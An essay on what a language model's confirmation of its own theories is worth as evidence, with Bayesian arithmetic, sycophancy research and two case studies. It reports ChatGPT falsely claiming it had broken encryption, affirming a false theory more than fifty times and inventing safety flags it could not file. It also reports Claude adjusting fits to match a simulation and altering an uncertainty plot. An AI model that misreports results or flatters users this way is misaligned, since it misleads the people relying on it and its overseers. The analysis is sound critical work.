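# When an AI model confirms its own scientific claims: what its later agreement is worth as evidence

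## How much a second "yes" should count

Post-hoc validation means asking, after someone has made a claim, whether it is right, and counting the answer as support. People who work out scientific ideas with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, often do this, since the model is already open and answers in seconds. They ask the model that helped write the theory, or a similar one, and take a "yes" as confirmation. How much that "yes" should count depends on how readily the model would also have agreed to a false theory, and on whether the second answer drew on anything the first did not.

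In an invented example, an amateur astronomer notices that the distances of the planets from the Sun grow in a fairly regular way, and asks a chatbot why. The model suggests that a standing wave in the disc of gas around the young Sun fixed the spacing, and it writes down an equation. The astronomer likes the idea very much and spends the next two hours asking for refinements. The model supplies a correction for Neptune, a name for the theory and a draft abstract. The astronomer then asks whether the theory is right. The model answers that the derivation is sound and that the agreement with the known planets strongly supports it. The astronomer now counts the original argument and the confirmation as two separate points in the theory's favour.

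### Where the second answer comes from

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) expresses the probability of a whole response as the product of these single-token probabilities, each of which depends on the prompt and all the tokens so far. The model produces its verdict on the planetary theory by the same process it used to produce the theory.

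A model's answer depends on its weights and its context. The weights are billions of numbers set during training, and a conversation normally doesn't change them. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the earlier conversation. By the time the astronomer asks for a verdict, the context contains the equation, the correction for Neptune, the abstract, a lot of enthusiasm and almost no criticism. A fresh context, such as a new chat with only the equation pasted in, contains none of that conversation. Many current systems can also search the web or run a program, which adds the results to the context.

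The enthusiasm matters because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what the user seems to want or believe, at the expense of accuracy. One cause is that developers commonly tune a model on people's preferences among its responses, which can reward agreement. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) cites work by Sharma and colleagues in which those preferences favoured sycophantic responses.

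Self-consistency is agreement among several answers that one model gives to the same question. It is also the name of a method in which the user asks a question many times and keeps the most common answer. The astronomer could have opened twenty new chats, asked in each one what sets the spacing of the planets, and counted how many answers named a standing wave. Self-verification means that a model judges whether its own earlier answer is correct, as the astronomer asked it to do in the closing question. The verifier is whatever does the judging, whether it is the same model, another model, a person or a program.

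### The arithmetic of a confirmation

Two rates describe how a verifier behaves. The true acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The likelihood ratio is the true acceptance rate divided by the false acceptance rate. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form in terms of odds:

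odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9.

Suppose that a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and that the verifier accepts 90% of true claims and 70% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such claims, 100 are true and 900 are false. The verifier accepts 90 of the true ones and 630 of the false ones, so 90 of its 720 acceptances are correct. Its "yes" therefore raises the claim's chance of being true from 10% to only 12.5%. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio of 90/70, or about 1.29, gives the same result, odds of 1 to 7.

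If the verifier accepted only 5% of false claims and everything else stayed the same, the likelihood ratio would be 18, wrong acceptances would fall from 630 to 45, and a "yes" would raise the chance that a claim is true to 67%. Both verifiers accept true claims at the same rate, so a user who tested them only on claims known to be true would see no difference between them.

These rates are illustrative, and measured rates vary with the model and the question. Still, a false acceptance rate of 70% is plausible. Brilliant cites a study by Tsui in which 14 models failed to correct mistakes in their own output 64.5% of the time on average, although they could correct the same mistakes when someone else appeared to have made them. Failing to correct a mistake is not quite the same as approving it, so this figure is only a rough indication of how high the false acceptance rate might be.

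Several consequences follow from the formula, and some of them run against intuition.

A high false acceptance rate limits how much evidence any "yes" can provide. If a verifier accepts 70% of false claims, its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.7, or 1.43, even if it accepts every true claim. That would raise the probability of a claim from 10% to at most 13.7%. Brilliant gives a more extreme example, in which a verifier accepts 99% of wrong hypotheses and its acceptance carries at most 0.014 bits of evidence, where one bit would double the odds.

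A "no" from the same lenient verifier is stronger evidence than its "yes". It rejects 10% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so a rejection divides the odds that the claim is true by three, lowering its probability from 10% to 3.6%. Someone who can consult only an agreeable model should therefore give its rare objections more weight than its agreement.

A harsher prompt helps only if it lowers acceptance of false claims by a larger factor than acceptance of true ones. Brilliant points out that telling the model to act as a hostile reviewer will shift its behaviour towards that of a hostile reviewer. Suppose that under such a prompt the model accepts 27% of true claims and 21% of false ones. The ratio is still 1.29, and an acceptance still leaves the claim's probability at 12.5%. Sycophancy also weakens the evidence, because to the extent that the answer follows the user's hopes, it is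 the same for true and false claims, and the ratio falls towards 1.

The starting odds also matter, and 10% is generous for a new physical theory developed in one evening's conversation. If the theory starts with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, even a "yes" from the strict verifier, with its ratio of 18, raises that chance to only about 1.8%. Claims this unlikely need either a much better check or several checks whose errors are unrelated.

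### Five acceptances, and five copies of a newspaper

The obvious way to get stronger evidence is to ask again. If five separate acceptances each multiplied the odds by 1.29, the total factor would be about 3.5, and the probability of the 10% claim would rise to 28%. The claim would still probably be false, but 28% is more than twice the 12.5% reached after one acceptance, and a user could apparently reach any level of confidence by continuing to ask.

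The multiplication is valid only if the acceptances are independent, meaning that one wrong "yes" to a false claim doesn't make a later wrong "yes" more likely. This is hard to believe with one model in one conversation, because the weights are the same each time and the context now includes the model's previous approval. If the later four acceptances merely repeat the first, they would occur whether the claim was true or false, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the chance stays at 12.5%.

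Real cases probably lie somewhere in between. Suppose that 60% of false claims contain a kind of error that the model never detects, so it accepts them every time. It accepts each of the other false claims a quarter of the time, at random, so its overall false acceptance rate is still 70%. Suppose also that it always accepts 90% of true claims and always rejects the rest. Five acceptances in a row then weed out nearly all the false claims that the model accepts only some of the time, but none of those it always accepts. The chance that the claim is true rises to 14.3%, and further acceptances would leave it there.

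Brilliant proves a general result of this kind. If a set of critiques share their blind spots, and nothing else connects their verdicts with the truth, then all the verdicts together tell a user no more about whether the claim is correct than the blind spots themselves would. This sets an upper limit on the evidence, and repeated questions can add evidence until they reach it. The proof therefore does not support, in general, Brilliant's stronger reading that many acceptances are worth no more than one. Still, the limit may be very low, and the user can't see it from inside the conversation, where each new approval feels like further evidence.

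Asking until the model agrees is even worse. Even if the five answers are fully independent, the lenient verifier will give at least one "yes" for practically every true claim and for 99.8% of false ones. A user who remembers only that at least one answer was "yes" has therefore learned almost nothing.

In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who is unsure when a train leaves and checks by recalling how the page of the timetable looked. He argues that the remembered page cannot confirm the remembered time unless there is some way to test the memory of the page. Justification, he writes, "consists in appealing to an independent authority". He compares the mistake to buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. The timetable is perhaps the closer analogy to self-verification, because the model's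 weights produce both the claim and the check on it.

A man who has read one copy of a newspaper can predict what the next copy will contain whether the story is true or false, so the second copy is no evidence for the story. It does test whether the first copy had a misprint. Repeating a question to a model has a similar use. The software that runs the model picks tokens partly at random, so any single answer may be a fluke, and self-consistency, which takes the most common of several answers, can expose it. If a model reaches the right number in 40% of its attempts and scatters the other 60% over many different wrong numbers, the most common answer over enough attempts will be the right one. If 60% of its attempts end in the same wrong number, more attempts make that number more likely to be the most common answer.

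### New facts and new reasoning

So far the example has treated all claims alike, but what a second look can achieve depends on what would settle the claim. Reasoning is enough to settle a mathematical claim, because the assumptions and the rules of inference contain everything needed to decide whether an equation follows. An empirical claim is about how the world happens to be, so settling it takes observations, and a model makes no new observations by thinking for another hour.

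Information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing can reveal about another, has an exact result on this point. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. Suppose that Z depends on X only through Y, so that anyone who knew Y would learn nothing more about X from Z. Then the data-processing inequality holds:

I(X;Y) ≥ I(X;Z)

Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas give a short proof in their textbook *Elements of Information Theory*. The information that Y and Z jointly carry about X equals what Z carries plus whatever Y adds to that. It also equals what Y carries plus whatever Z adds to that. By assumption Z adds nothing to Y, and the amount that Y adds to Z cannot be negative, so Y carries at least as much information about X as Z does. The result covers random as well as deterministic processing, so it still holds when a model picks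 its tokens partly by chance.

In the astronomer's example, X is how the planets actually came to be spaced as they are, Y is the model's weights together with its context, and Z is any further answer. However long the model deliberates, its answer cannot carry more information about the early solar system than the weights and context already did. The assumption fails, and the conclusion no longer follows, if the answer also draws on another source of information about the world, such as new measurements the user pastes in or a catalogue of orbits the model retrieves.

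A second answer can still teach the user something, because the inequality compares it with everything in the weights and the context, and the user has seen only a small part of that. For example, the second answer can mention a published measurement that was in the training data but that the first answer left out. The user then learns a fact about the world, although the model has no new information. Repeated asking cannot produce a measurement that never reached the model.

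Experimental physicists face the same restriction. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, divide an experiment into collecting data, summarising it, modelling it and drawing inferences. They call the first stage largely irreversible because later analysis cannot recover information that the detector did not capture. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, produces 40 million proton collisions a second, and automatic systems have microseconds to select the interesting ones to record. Better software can later find more only in the collisions that were recorded.

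Applied to mathematics, however, the inequality gives the odd result that proofs convey no information. A theorem follows from the axioms, so by this way of counting, a person who has the axioms has no uncertainty left for a proof to remove. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to the classical theory's assumption that whoever receives the information has unlimited computing power. Mathematicians have limited computing power, and they plainly gain knowledge by reasoning from axioms. The paper also discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. A short description of the rules and the training procedure determines the strategies it learned, but nobody could have worked them out from that description without running the computation.

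Factoring is another example. The number 8,051 is the product of two primes, and the number alone determines which two. Most people would still need a few minutes to find them, and would rightly feel they had learned something. If they are told that the primes are 83 and 97, they can confirm it with a single multiplication.

Further computation does not always help in this way. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict what a row of cells would look like after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. With one rule, the models quickly learned everything there was to learn. With another, they made no progress because the results were effectively random to a learner with limited computing power. With a third, their predictions kept improving as training continued. All three rules are about equally simple to write down, so the length of a rule does not indicate how much further computation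 will reveal.

Self-verification may help because checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Huang and colleagues accept that a model cannot create information it lacks by judging its own output, but they argue that judging can bring out "hidden knowledge" that the model may hold and ordinary generation misses. In one experiment, they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one to which the model itself assigned the highest probability. Across seven models and six tasks, this was often more accurate than the usual shortcut of taking the most likely token at each step, even though no outside source had told the models which answers were right.

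Further work by the same model can be evidence for a mathematical claim, and the formula for the odds still applies. If the model checks the derivation line by line and so accepts only 5% of false derivations, rather than the 70% it would accept after a quick look, its "yes" should raise the odds more. If it repeats its earlier mistake while checking, its second "yes" adds no evidence.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) tested self-verification on two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge emphasizes reasoning and combining pieces of knowledge, while TruthfulQA collects questions on which common misconceptions suggest a wrong answer. Each of five small open models chose an answer and then judged whether that answer was true or false. Phalod used the probability of "true" as a confidence score and measured how often a right answer scored higher than a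 wrong one, where guessing gives 0.5. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, self-verification scored 0.886, compared with 0.555 for the probability the model had originally assigned to its choice. On TruthfulQA the gain was much smaller, from 0.593 to 0.667. With the default wording, TinyLlama, the smallest model, dropped from 0.562 to 0.363 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

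That is roughly what we would expect if self-verification catches slips in reasoning but misses errors the model absorbed in training. But the fit is loose. For a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a system built for reasoning, self-verification was a worse guide than the original probabilities on both sets, and Phalod does not treat the two sets as cleanly separating kinds of error. Adding up the original probabilities differently was also often a better guide than self-verification, and it required no extra computation. All five models are far smaller than those people now use to develop theories, so the numbers do not carry over to the larger models, though the dependence on the type of question may.

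Scientific theories usually contain claims of both kinds, and a single "yes" covers both. When the astronomer asked whether the theory was right, part of the question was whether the equation follows from the assumption of a standing wave. A careful second derivation, even by the same model, could raise the odds of that considerably. The other part was whether such a wave ever existed. The known planets provide little evidence about this, because the astronomer and the model adjusted the equation until it fitted them. A proper test needs orbits that were not used in the fitting, such as those of planets around other stars, and somebody has to get them from a telescope or a catalogue.

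## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: a theory confirmed for three weeks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lives outside Toronto, was in much the same position as the invented astronomer for three weeks in May 2025. He developed a mathematical theory with ChatGPT and asked it more than 50 times whether the theory was real, and it reassured him each time. The New York Times published the story that August, and DT Next also ran the article, as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

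### From pi to a broken internet

On 6 May Brooks and his eight-year-old son watched a video about memorising 300 digits of pi, and Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number in simple terms. The conversation moved on to number theory and physics. When Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner, a former board member of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, reviewed the transcript for the newspaper and saw this as the turning point. ChatGPT's answers had been fairly plain and accurate until then, but they became flattering.

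Over the following days Brooks supplied ideas and ChatGPT turned them into a framework it called Chronoarithmics, in which numbers "emerge" over time rather than being fixed. ChatGPT suggested uses in logistics, cryptography, astronomy and quantum physics. Brooks wanted proof, so ChatGPT ran what it described as simulations, including an attempt to break the encryption that protects payments and private messages. It began by writing real programs. When these made little progress, it reported success anyway, and Brooks didn't know enough to recognize that the report was false.

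If the report had been true, the internet would have been in danger. Brooks wrote to warn security professionals and government agencies, as ChatGPT had advised. The only reply came from a mathematician at a US federal agency, who asked for proof. ChatGPT described the others' silence as a sign of how serious the findings were.

The reporters showed the work to the mathematician Terence Tao, who found neither the formulas nor the programs convincing and said they mixed the technical meanings of terms with looser ones. According to Futurism, Brooks once misspelled the theory's name as "chromoarithmics", and ChatGPT adopted the new spelling without comment. The conversation took 300 hours in total, during which Brooks wrote 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million.

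### More than fifty reality checks

Brooks had doubts from the start. Eight hours after his question about pi, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It answered that he was "not even remotely crazy" and listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. In an interview with Michigan Public (2026), Brooks recalled asking how someone who hadn't graduated from high school could be making mathematical discoveries. ChatGPT treated his lack of schooling as part of the explanation. Near the end, when the experts still hadn't replied, he asked whether the whole thing could have been a hallucination, and ChatGPT replied, "The work is sound."

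ChatGPT accepted this false theory every time. It could not have done so more often if the theory had been true, so in the terms of the previous section, each "yes" had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1, and all fifty together left the odds roughly unchanged. Fifty answers about one theory don't establish how often ChatGPT accepted false theories in general. But Brooks could have tested that by spending an evening discussing a theory he knew to be nonsense with ChatGPT and then asking for a reality check.

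Brooks described to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which he used at work, what he and ChatGPT had built and what it could do. Gemini put the chance that this was true at "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and said the story illustrated how a language model can produce convincing but false narratives. Brooks confronted ChatGPT with this reply, and after a long exchange it conceded.

To test whether Gemini was simply the better judge, the reporters gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the transcript, each fewer than 20 messages long, and asked for the next reply. Both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

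Gemini rejected the theory when it was given a summary and went along with it when it was given the conversation. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the version of Gemini that Brooks used at work may not have been the one the reporters tested, and the summary and the transcript were different texts. Still, it is good evidence that the context mattered more than the choice of model. It is weaker evidence that Gemini can judge mathematics, because Brooks gave it a description of extraordinary powers, which almost anyone would call improbable without checking an equation. Gemini might have been just as dismissive of a real discovery described that way.

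Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later obtained the transcript and measured ChatGPT's agreeableness with publicly released classifiers (programs that label messages) that OpenAI had developed with the MIT Media Lab. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025) reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Landymore's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* gives the same percentages as if they covered the whole conversation. The percentages describe the text that ChatGPT already had in its context each time Brooks asked for a verdict on his theory. They are not false acceptance rates, because most of the messages were not verdicts.

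Adler also found that ChatGPT kept inventing checks after the theory had collapsed. When Brooks told it to report itself, it replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that people at OpenAI would review the conversation. It could not submit flags or trigger a review. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years and knew this, but he told Nolan (2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*) that the messages were convincing enough to make him ask the company whether something had changed, though nothing had. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

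### How training rewards agreement

A developer first trains a language model to predict text. To make it useful as an assistant, the developer then shows people pairs of responses to the same prompt and records which they prefer. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to give each response a score that predicts those choices, then adjusts the assistant's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

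This procedure doesn't require anyone to check whether a response is true. A rater who can't follow a proof can still prefer the reply that praises it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues labelled responses in preference data collected by Anthropic for qualities such as truthfulness, an authoritative tone and agreement with the user's beliefs, then estimated how well each quality predicted the raters' choices. Agreement with the user was among the best predictors, although the effect of any single quality was small. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one.

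A small preference can become a large one in training. Suppose that raters choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The usual mathematical model of such choices treats the difference between two scores as the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one reply to the other, which here are 55 to 45. If training then finds the best possible balance between high scores and the penalty, the result is:

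odds of the agreeable reply after training = odds before × (55/45)^k

The number k is larger when the penalty is weaker. With k = 10, the factor is about 7.4, so a model that originally gave the agreeable reply half the time now gives it 88% of the time. The 55% and the value of k are invented, and real training rarely reaches the exact optimum. But the calculation shows how raters with a slight preference for agreement could produce a model that agrees most of the time.

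In April 2025, less than two weeks before Brooks asked about pi, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because users found it absurdly flattering. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI also admitted that the update had validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Brooks began his conversation after the withdrawal, so he was using a version that OpenAI considered more balanced.

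Ratings may not be the only cause of sycophancy. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models state what they assumed about the person asking. In datasets of questions such as "am I in the wrong?", the most frequent two-word phrase in these assumptions was "seeking validation". The researchers then found patterns in the models' internal activity that went with such assumptions. Strengthening or weakening these patterns changed how sycophantic the answers were, which suggests that the assumptions help cause the behaviour. They also found that people want more objective answers from an AI than from another person to the same question. Models that learned from conversations between people don't account for this difference. Brooks seems to have wanted to know whether he sounded crazy, though someone who asks a friend that question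 may well be hoping for comfort.

### What a request for a reality check changes

A request for a reality check adds to the model's context but removes nothing from it. When Brooks asked whether the work was a hallucination, ChatGPT still based its reply partly on the earlier praise, the reported success against encryption and his own excitement. Toner compared chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. Because the conversation was by then about a world-changing discovery, ChatGPT would have been unlikely to advise him to get some sleep and talk to a friend.

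The way a user phrases a message also affects how sycophantic the model's answer is. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared questions with statements. It also varied how certain the statements sounded, whether they used "I" or described what the user thinks, and whether they were affirmations or negations. Statements drew substantially more sycophancy than questions. Sycophancy rose steadily with the certainty the user expressed, and it was higher when the statement was in the first person. Turning a statement into a question before the model answered it reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic.

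Asking a question instead of stating a belief is useful at the start of a conversation. "Does a standing wave explain the spacing of the planets?" should get a more honest reply than "I'm sure a standing wave explains it". Asking probably helps less later on. Brooks phrased many of his reality checks as questions, but by then the context was full of confident statements, most of them ChatGPT's.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites two 2025 studies of how often models give in to a user who is wrong. In the first, by Wang and colleagues, a phrase such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. In the second, by Fanous and colleagues, models answering medical and mathematical questions switched from a correct answer to an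 incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. Current models may do better. In a 2026 analysis of people asking Claude for personal guidance, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality.

### True examples, chosen to please

Batista and Griffiths were mainly interested in how a chatbot can mislead a user without saying anything false. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Each of 557 participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but a natural guess is a narrower rule, such as even numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right, from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running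 OpenAI's GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups and gave the chatbot different instructions for each. The results for four of them were:

| How the chatbot picked sequences | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| From a fixed list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
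| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No instruction on how to pick | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

Without special instructions, the chatbot had about the same effect as one instructed to confirm whatever the participant believed. People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often, and most of those who didn't find it became less confident in their wrong answer.

In the remaining group, the chatbot had instructions to praise the participants and make them feel intelligent, but none about which sequences to show. Of these participants, 11.8% found the rule, no worse than when the chatbot had no instructions at all. The harm seems to have come less from flattery than from the choice of examples. If so, a user who has learned to ignore compliments could still be misled by the examples.

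There are 125,000 ordered sequences of three even numbers up to 100, allowing repeats, and the numbers go up by two each time in only 48 of them. Suppose a participant guesses "going up by two" and the next sequence is 8, 10, 12. If the sequence was drawn at random from those the rule allows, it is about 2,600 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and the participant is right to become much more confident. If the chatbot chose 8, 10, 12 because it fitted the guess, the same sequence would have appeared under either rule, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

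Batista and Griffiths prove a general version for users who revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. A sycophantic source draws its examples from the user's current guess, whereas an honest source draws them from the way the world works. If users state each guess in proportion to how likely they think it is, then across all users the sycophantic examples are distributed as their beliefs predicted, so on average those beliefs don't change. But when one user keeps stating the same guess, the examples keep fitting it, and the user grows more confident in it whether or not it is true. The user's only error of reasoning is trusting that the examples were not selected.

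The experiment was short, with a median time of 5.4 minutes, and participants had little at stake. More people dropped out of the random group than out of the others, but too few to explain the gap in how many found the rule. The experiment offers an explanation for why three weeks of new material felt like progress to Brooks. ChatGPT generated each application of Chronoarithmics, from logistics to quantum physics, on the assumption that the theory was right, so Brooks received a long series of examples that were bound to fit it.

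### False theorems and settled science

Language models sometimes confirm false claims even in mathematics, where a false theorem has no valid proof. BrokenMath (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) tested how models respond when a user asks them to prove one. The researchers took problems from 2025 competitions, used a language model to change each statement into a plausible false one, and had an expert review the results. GPT-5, the best model tested, still produced a "proof" for 29% of the false statements. Models did worse on problems they could not solve in their original form. They did worse again when the conversation presented the false theorem as their own earlier work, which is close to ChatGPT's position with Brooks.

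Supplying a bad proof on request differs somewhat from approving one. But if a model accepted false theorems at that rate, its "yes" would have a likelihood ratio of at most 3.4. That could raise a claim's probability from 10% to no more than 28%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-5, so the figure is more useful as a warning about this type of error than as an estimate for today's systems.

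Models do not give way to the user in every test. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested whether three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, would back away from the scientific consensus on climate change, vaccines and evolution when a user sounded sceptical. Cheon kept the question the same, varied the user's attitude from neutral to strongly sceptical, and collected 135,000 responses. None of the models began treating settled science as one opinion among several. On climate change, Llama used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was strongly sceptical. Qwen asserted it somewhat more, in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly changed.

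This counts against the idea that models always follow the user, but the resistance had limits. Over five turns of increasing pressure on climate change, Llama rejected myths more firmly but stated the facts less firmly, and Qwen's resistance weakened overall. On vaccines, Llama's rebuttals of myths grew slightly weaker even within a single turn. Mistral may have stayed steady only because it barely registered the user's doubts. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from each model's internal activity whether the user was sceptical, and they were always right for Llama and Qwen but right only 72% of the time for Mistral.

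These results probably differ from the Brooks case because of the subject. A model is trained on an enormous amount of text saying that human activity is warming the planet, which makes it less likely to agree with a sceptical user. Nobody had written about Chronoarithmics before May 2025, so nothing in the training data directly contradicted it. Anyone with a truly new theory is in the same situation, because there is no consensus about it for the model to repeat.

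Greater capability appears to help, at least on moral questions. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) reports three studies of eight models and found that the stronger models abandoned their initial position much less often when others opposed it. But the models were also influenced by whether a position was attributed to them, which is not evidence for it. This matters in a long collaboration, where the model has already made nearly every claim it is asked about.

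### A fresh review that hides the author

By September 2025 enough people had come to believe in discoveries like Brooks's that eggsyntax, a contributor to the web forum LessWrong, wrote a guide for them. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* (2025) recommends that users take the idea to a leading model they have never discussed it with, preferably from a new account. If that isn't possible, it recommends switching off memory and personalisation, because ChatGPT can recall earlier chats by default and its enthusiasm may carry over into a new one.

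The user attaches a document that sets out the theory and its evidence, and asks for a critical analysis without saying who wrote the document. Using eggsyntax's prompt, the user asks whether the project is scientifically valid and new, and whether the mathematics is correct. The user also tells the model that some people do interesting research with language models while others only believe they do, and asks which is the case here. The model must consider several hypotheses, give each a probability, and finish with an email to the author. The user should decide how much weight to give the verdict before reading it, since otherwise it is very easy to find a reason to dismiss bad news.

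Most of this follows from the experiments above. The new context contains no praise, there is no author present for the model to flatter, and the claim is phrased as a question. But the first model may have written most of the attached document, which would still have its polish, and the reviewing model may be prone to the same mistakes, so some errors can survive a fresh context. The remark about people who have fooled themselves could also make the reviewer harsher on good and bad theories alike, which would leave the likelihood ratio unchanged.

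It is hard to say how well the method works. Something close to it worked immediately for Brooks, although he described the theory in his own words and didn't use this prompt. eggsyntax tried the prompt on a number of cases but doesn't report how many false theories it caught or how many sound ones it rejected, and both numbers are needed to estimate a likelihood ratio. The trials led eggsyntax to stop recommending Gemini, the model that had helped Brooks, because it became sycophantic too easily even with this prompt.

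The guide also warns against showing a critical review to the model that helped develop the theory. A model that has already misled the user will probably do so again by explaining why the criticism is wrong. eggsyntax suggests asking the new model how to fix the problems it found, but adds that it too may become agreeable once the discussion is long enough to reveal what the user wants. Brooks went back to ChatGPT, which eventually admitted that the theory was false. That admission is no stronger as evidence than the fifty reassurances, because Brooks had stopped believing the theory by then. A model that agrees with its user would have changed its answer when he did, just as a model can agree with a paper and then with the paper's critic.

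For this reason eggsyntax considers the next step more important than the review. In that step, the user states a specific, quantitative hypothesis, publishes its predictions in advance, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. Charlie Steiner, commenting on the guide, objected that plenty of good science has no such hypothesis, for example when someone explains existing data or builds a new instrument. eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that people who had been fooled would seize on any exception. The guide does make one exception, for pure mathematics, where there is no experiment to run. In that case it advises the user to get feedback from a different source.

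## Matthew Schwartz and Claude: "verified" without checking

In the last two weeks of December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a professor of theoretical physics at Harvard, supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation in particle physics. Unlike Allan Brooks, who couldn't judge the mathematics that ChatGPT gave him, Schwartz could judge almost everything he got from Claude, and he described several assurances that turned out to be false. His account, *Vibe physics* (Schwartz, 2026), is on the website of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, although much of it is unflattering to the model.

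Schwartz gave Claude only written instructions. He didn't edit its files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to give it work by GPT and Gemini. He chose a problem that he might give a second-year graduate student and that he was confident he could solve himself.

### A cliff at three-quarters

When an electron and its antiparticle collide, their energy can turn into a spray of new particles. The C-parameter is a number from 0 to 1 that describes the shape of the spray. It is 0 when the particles fly off in two opposite directions and 1 when they spread evenly in all directions. Physicists use the theory of the strong nuclear force to predict how often each value occurs. They start with a rough approximation and add corrections that account for more and more particles.

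Three particles can't produce a C above 3/4, the value they reach when they share the energy equally and fly apart at 120 degrees. The simplest prediction therefore drops abruptly to zero there. The next correction adds a fourth particle, which makes higher values possible. But this correction contains the squared logarithm of C − 3/4, which grows without limit as C approaches 3/4 from above. Physicists call this feature a Sudakov shoulder.

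Resummation solves this problem by adding up the largest terms from all the corrections at once. Suppose the true answer contains the factor e^(−x), where x is proportional to the squared logarithm. Written as a series, the factor is 1 − x + x²/2 and so on. If x is 2.5, stopping after two terms gives −1.5, but the factor must lie between 0 and 1. The whole series adds up to about 0.08.

Resumming the C-parameter requires a factorization formula, which splits the prediction into parts that can be calculated separately. A hard function describes the original collision, jet functions describe the narrow sprays that the three main particles turn into, and a soft function describes the low-energy radiation around them. Every later result in the project depended on this formula.

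### Twenty pages in three days

Claude worked from a list of 102 tasks it had drawn up with help from GPT and Gemini. It saved each result in a file and read its earlier summaries before going on. After completing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, it said it was ready for the second. By the end of the third day it had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft with equations, plots and references. Its predicted curve matched results from EVENT2, a program that simulates collisions.

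When Schwartz then read the draft and questioned a term containing the logarithm of 3, Claude admitted that it had been "just masking the problem". It had been adjusting parameters until the plots matched instead of looking for the errors that made them differ. Agreement with a simulation is normally good evidence because a wrong formula seldom produces it. But if Claude adjusts the curve until it agrees, the agreement appears whether the formula is right or wrong, and its likelihood ratio falls towards 1.

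Claude fixed most of these mistakes within a couple of days, and found nothing more when it double-checked. Schwartz then asked for a plot with an uncertainty band. The usual way to make one is to vary the energy scales in the hard, jet and soft parts of the calculation and see how far the curve moves. Claude left out the hard variations because they looked too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. The correct plot in the finished paper looks so similar that even an expert could not have told the two apart by eye.

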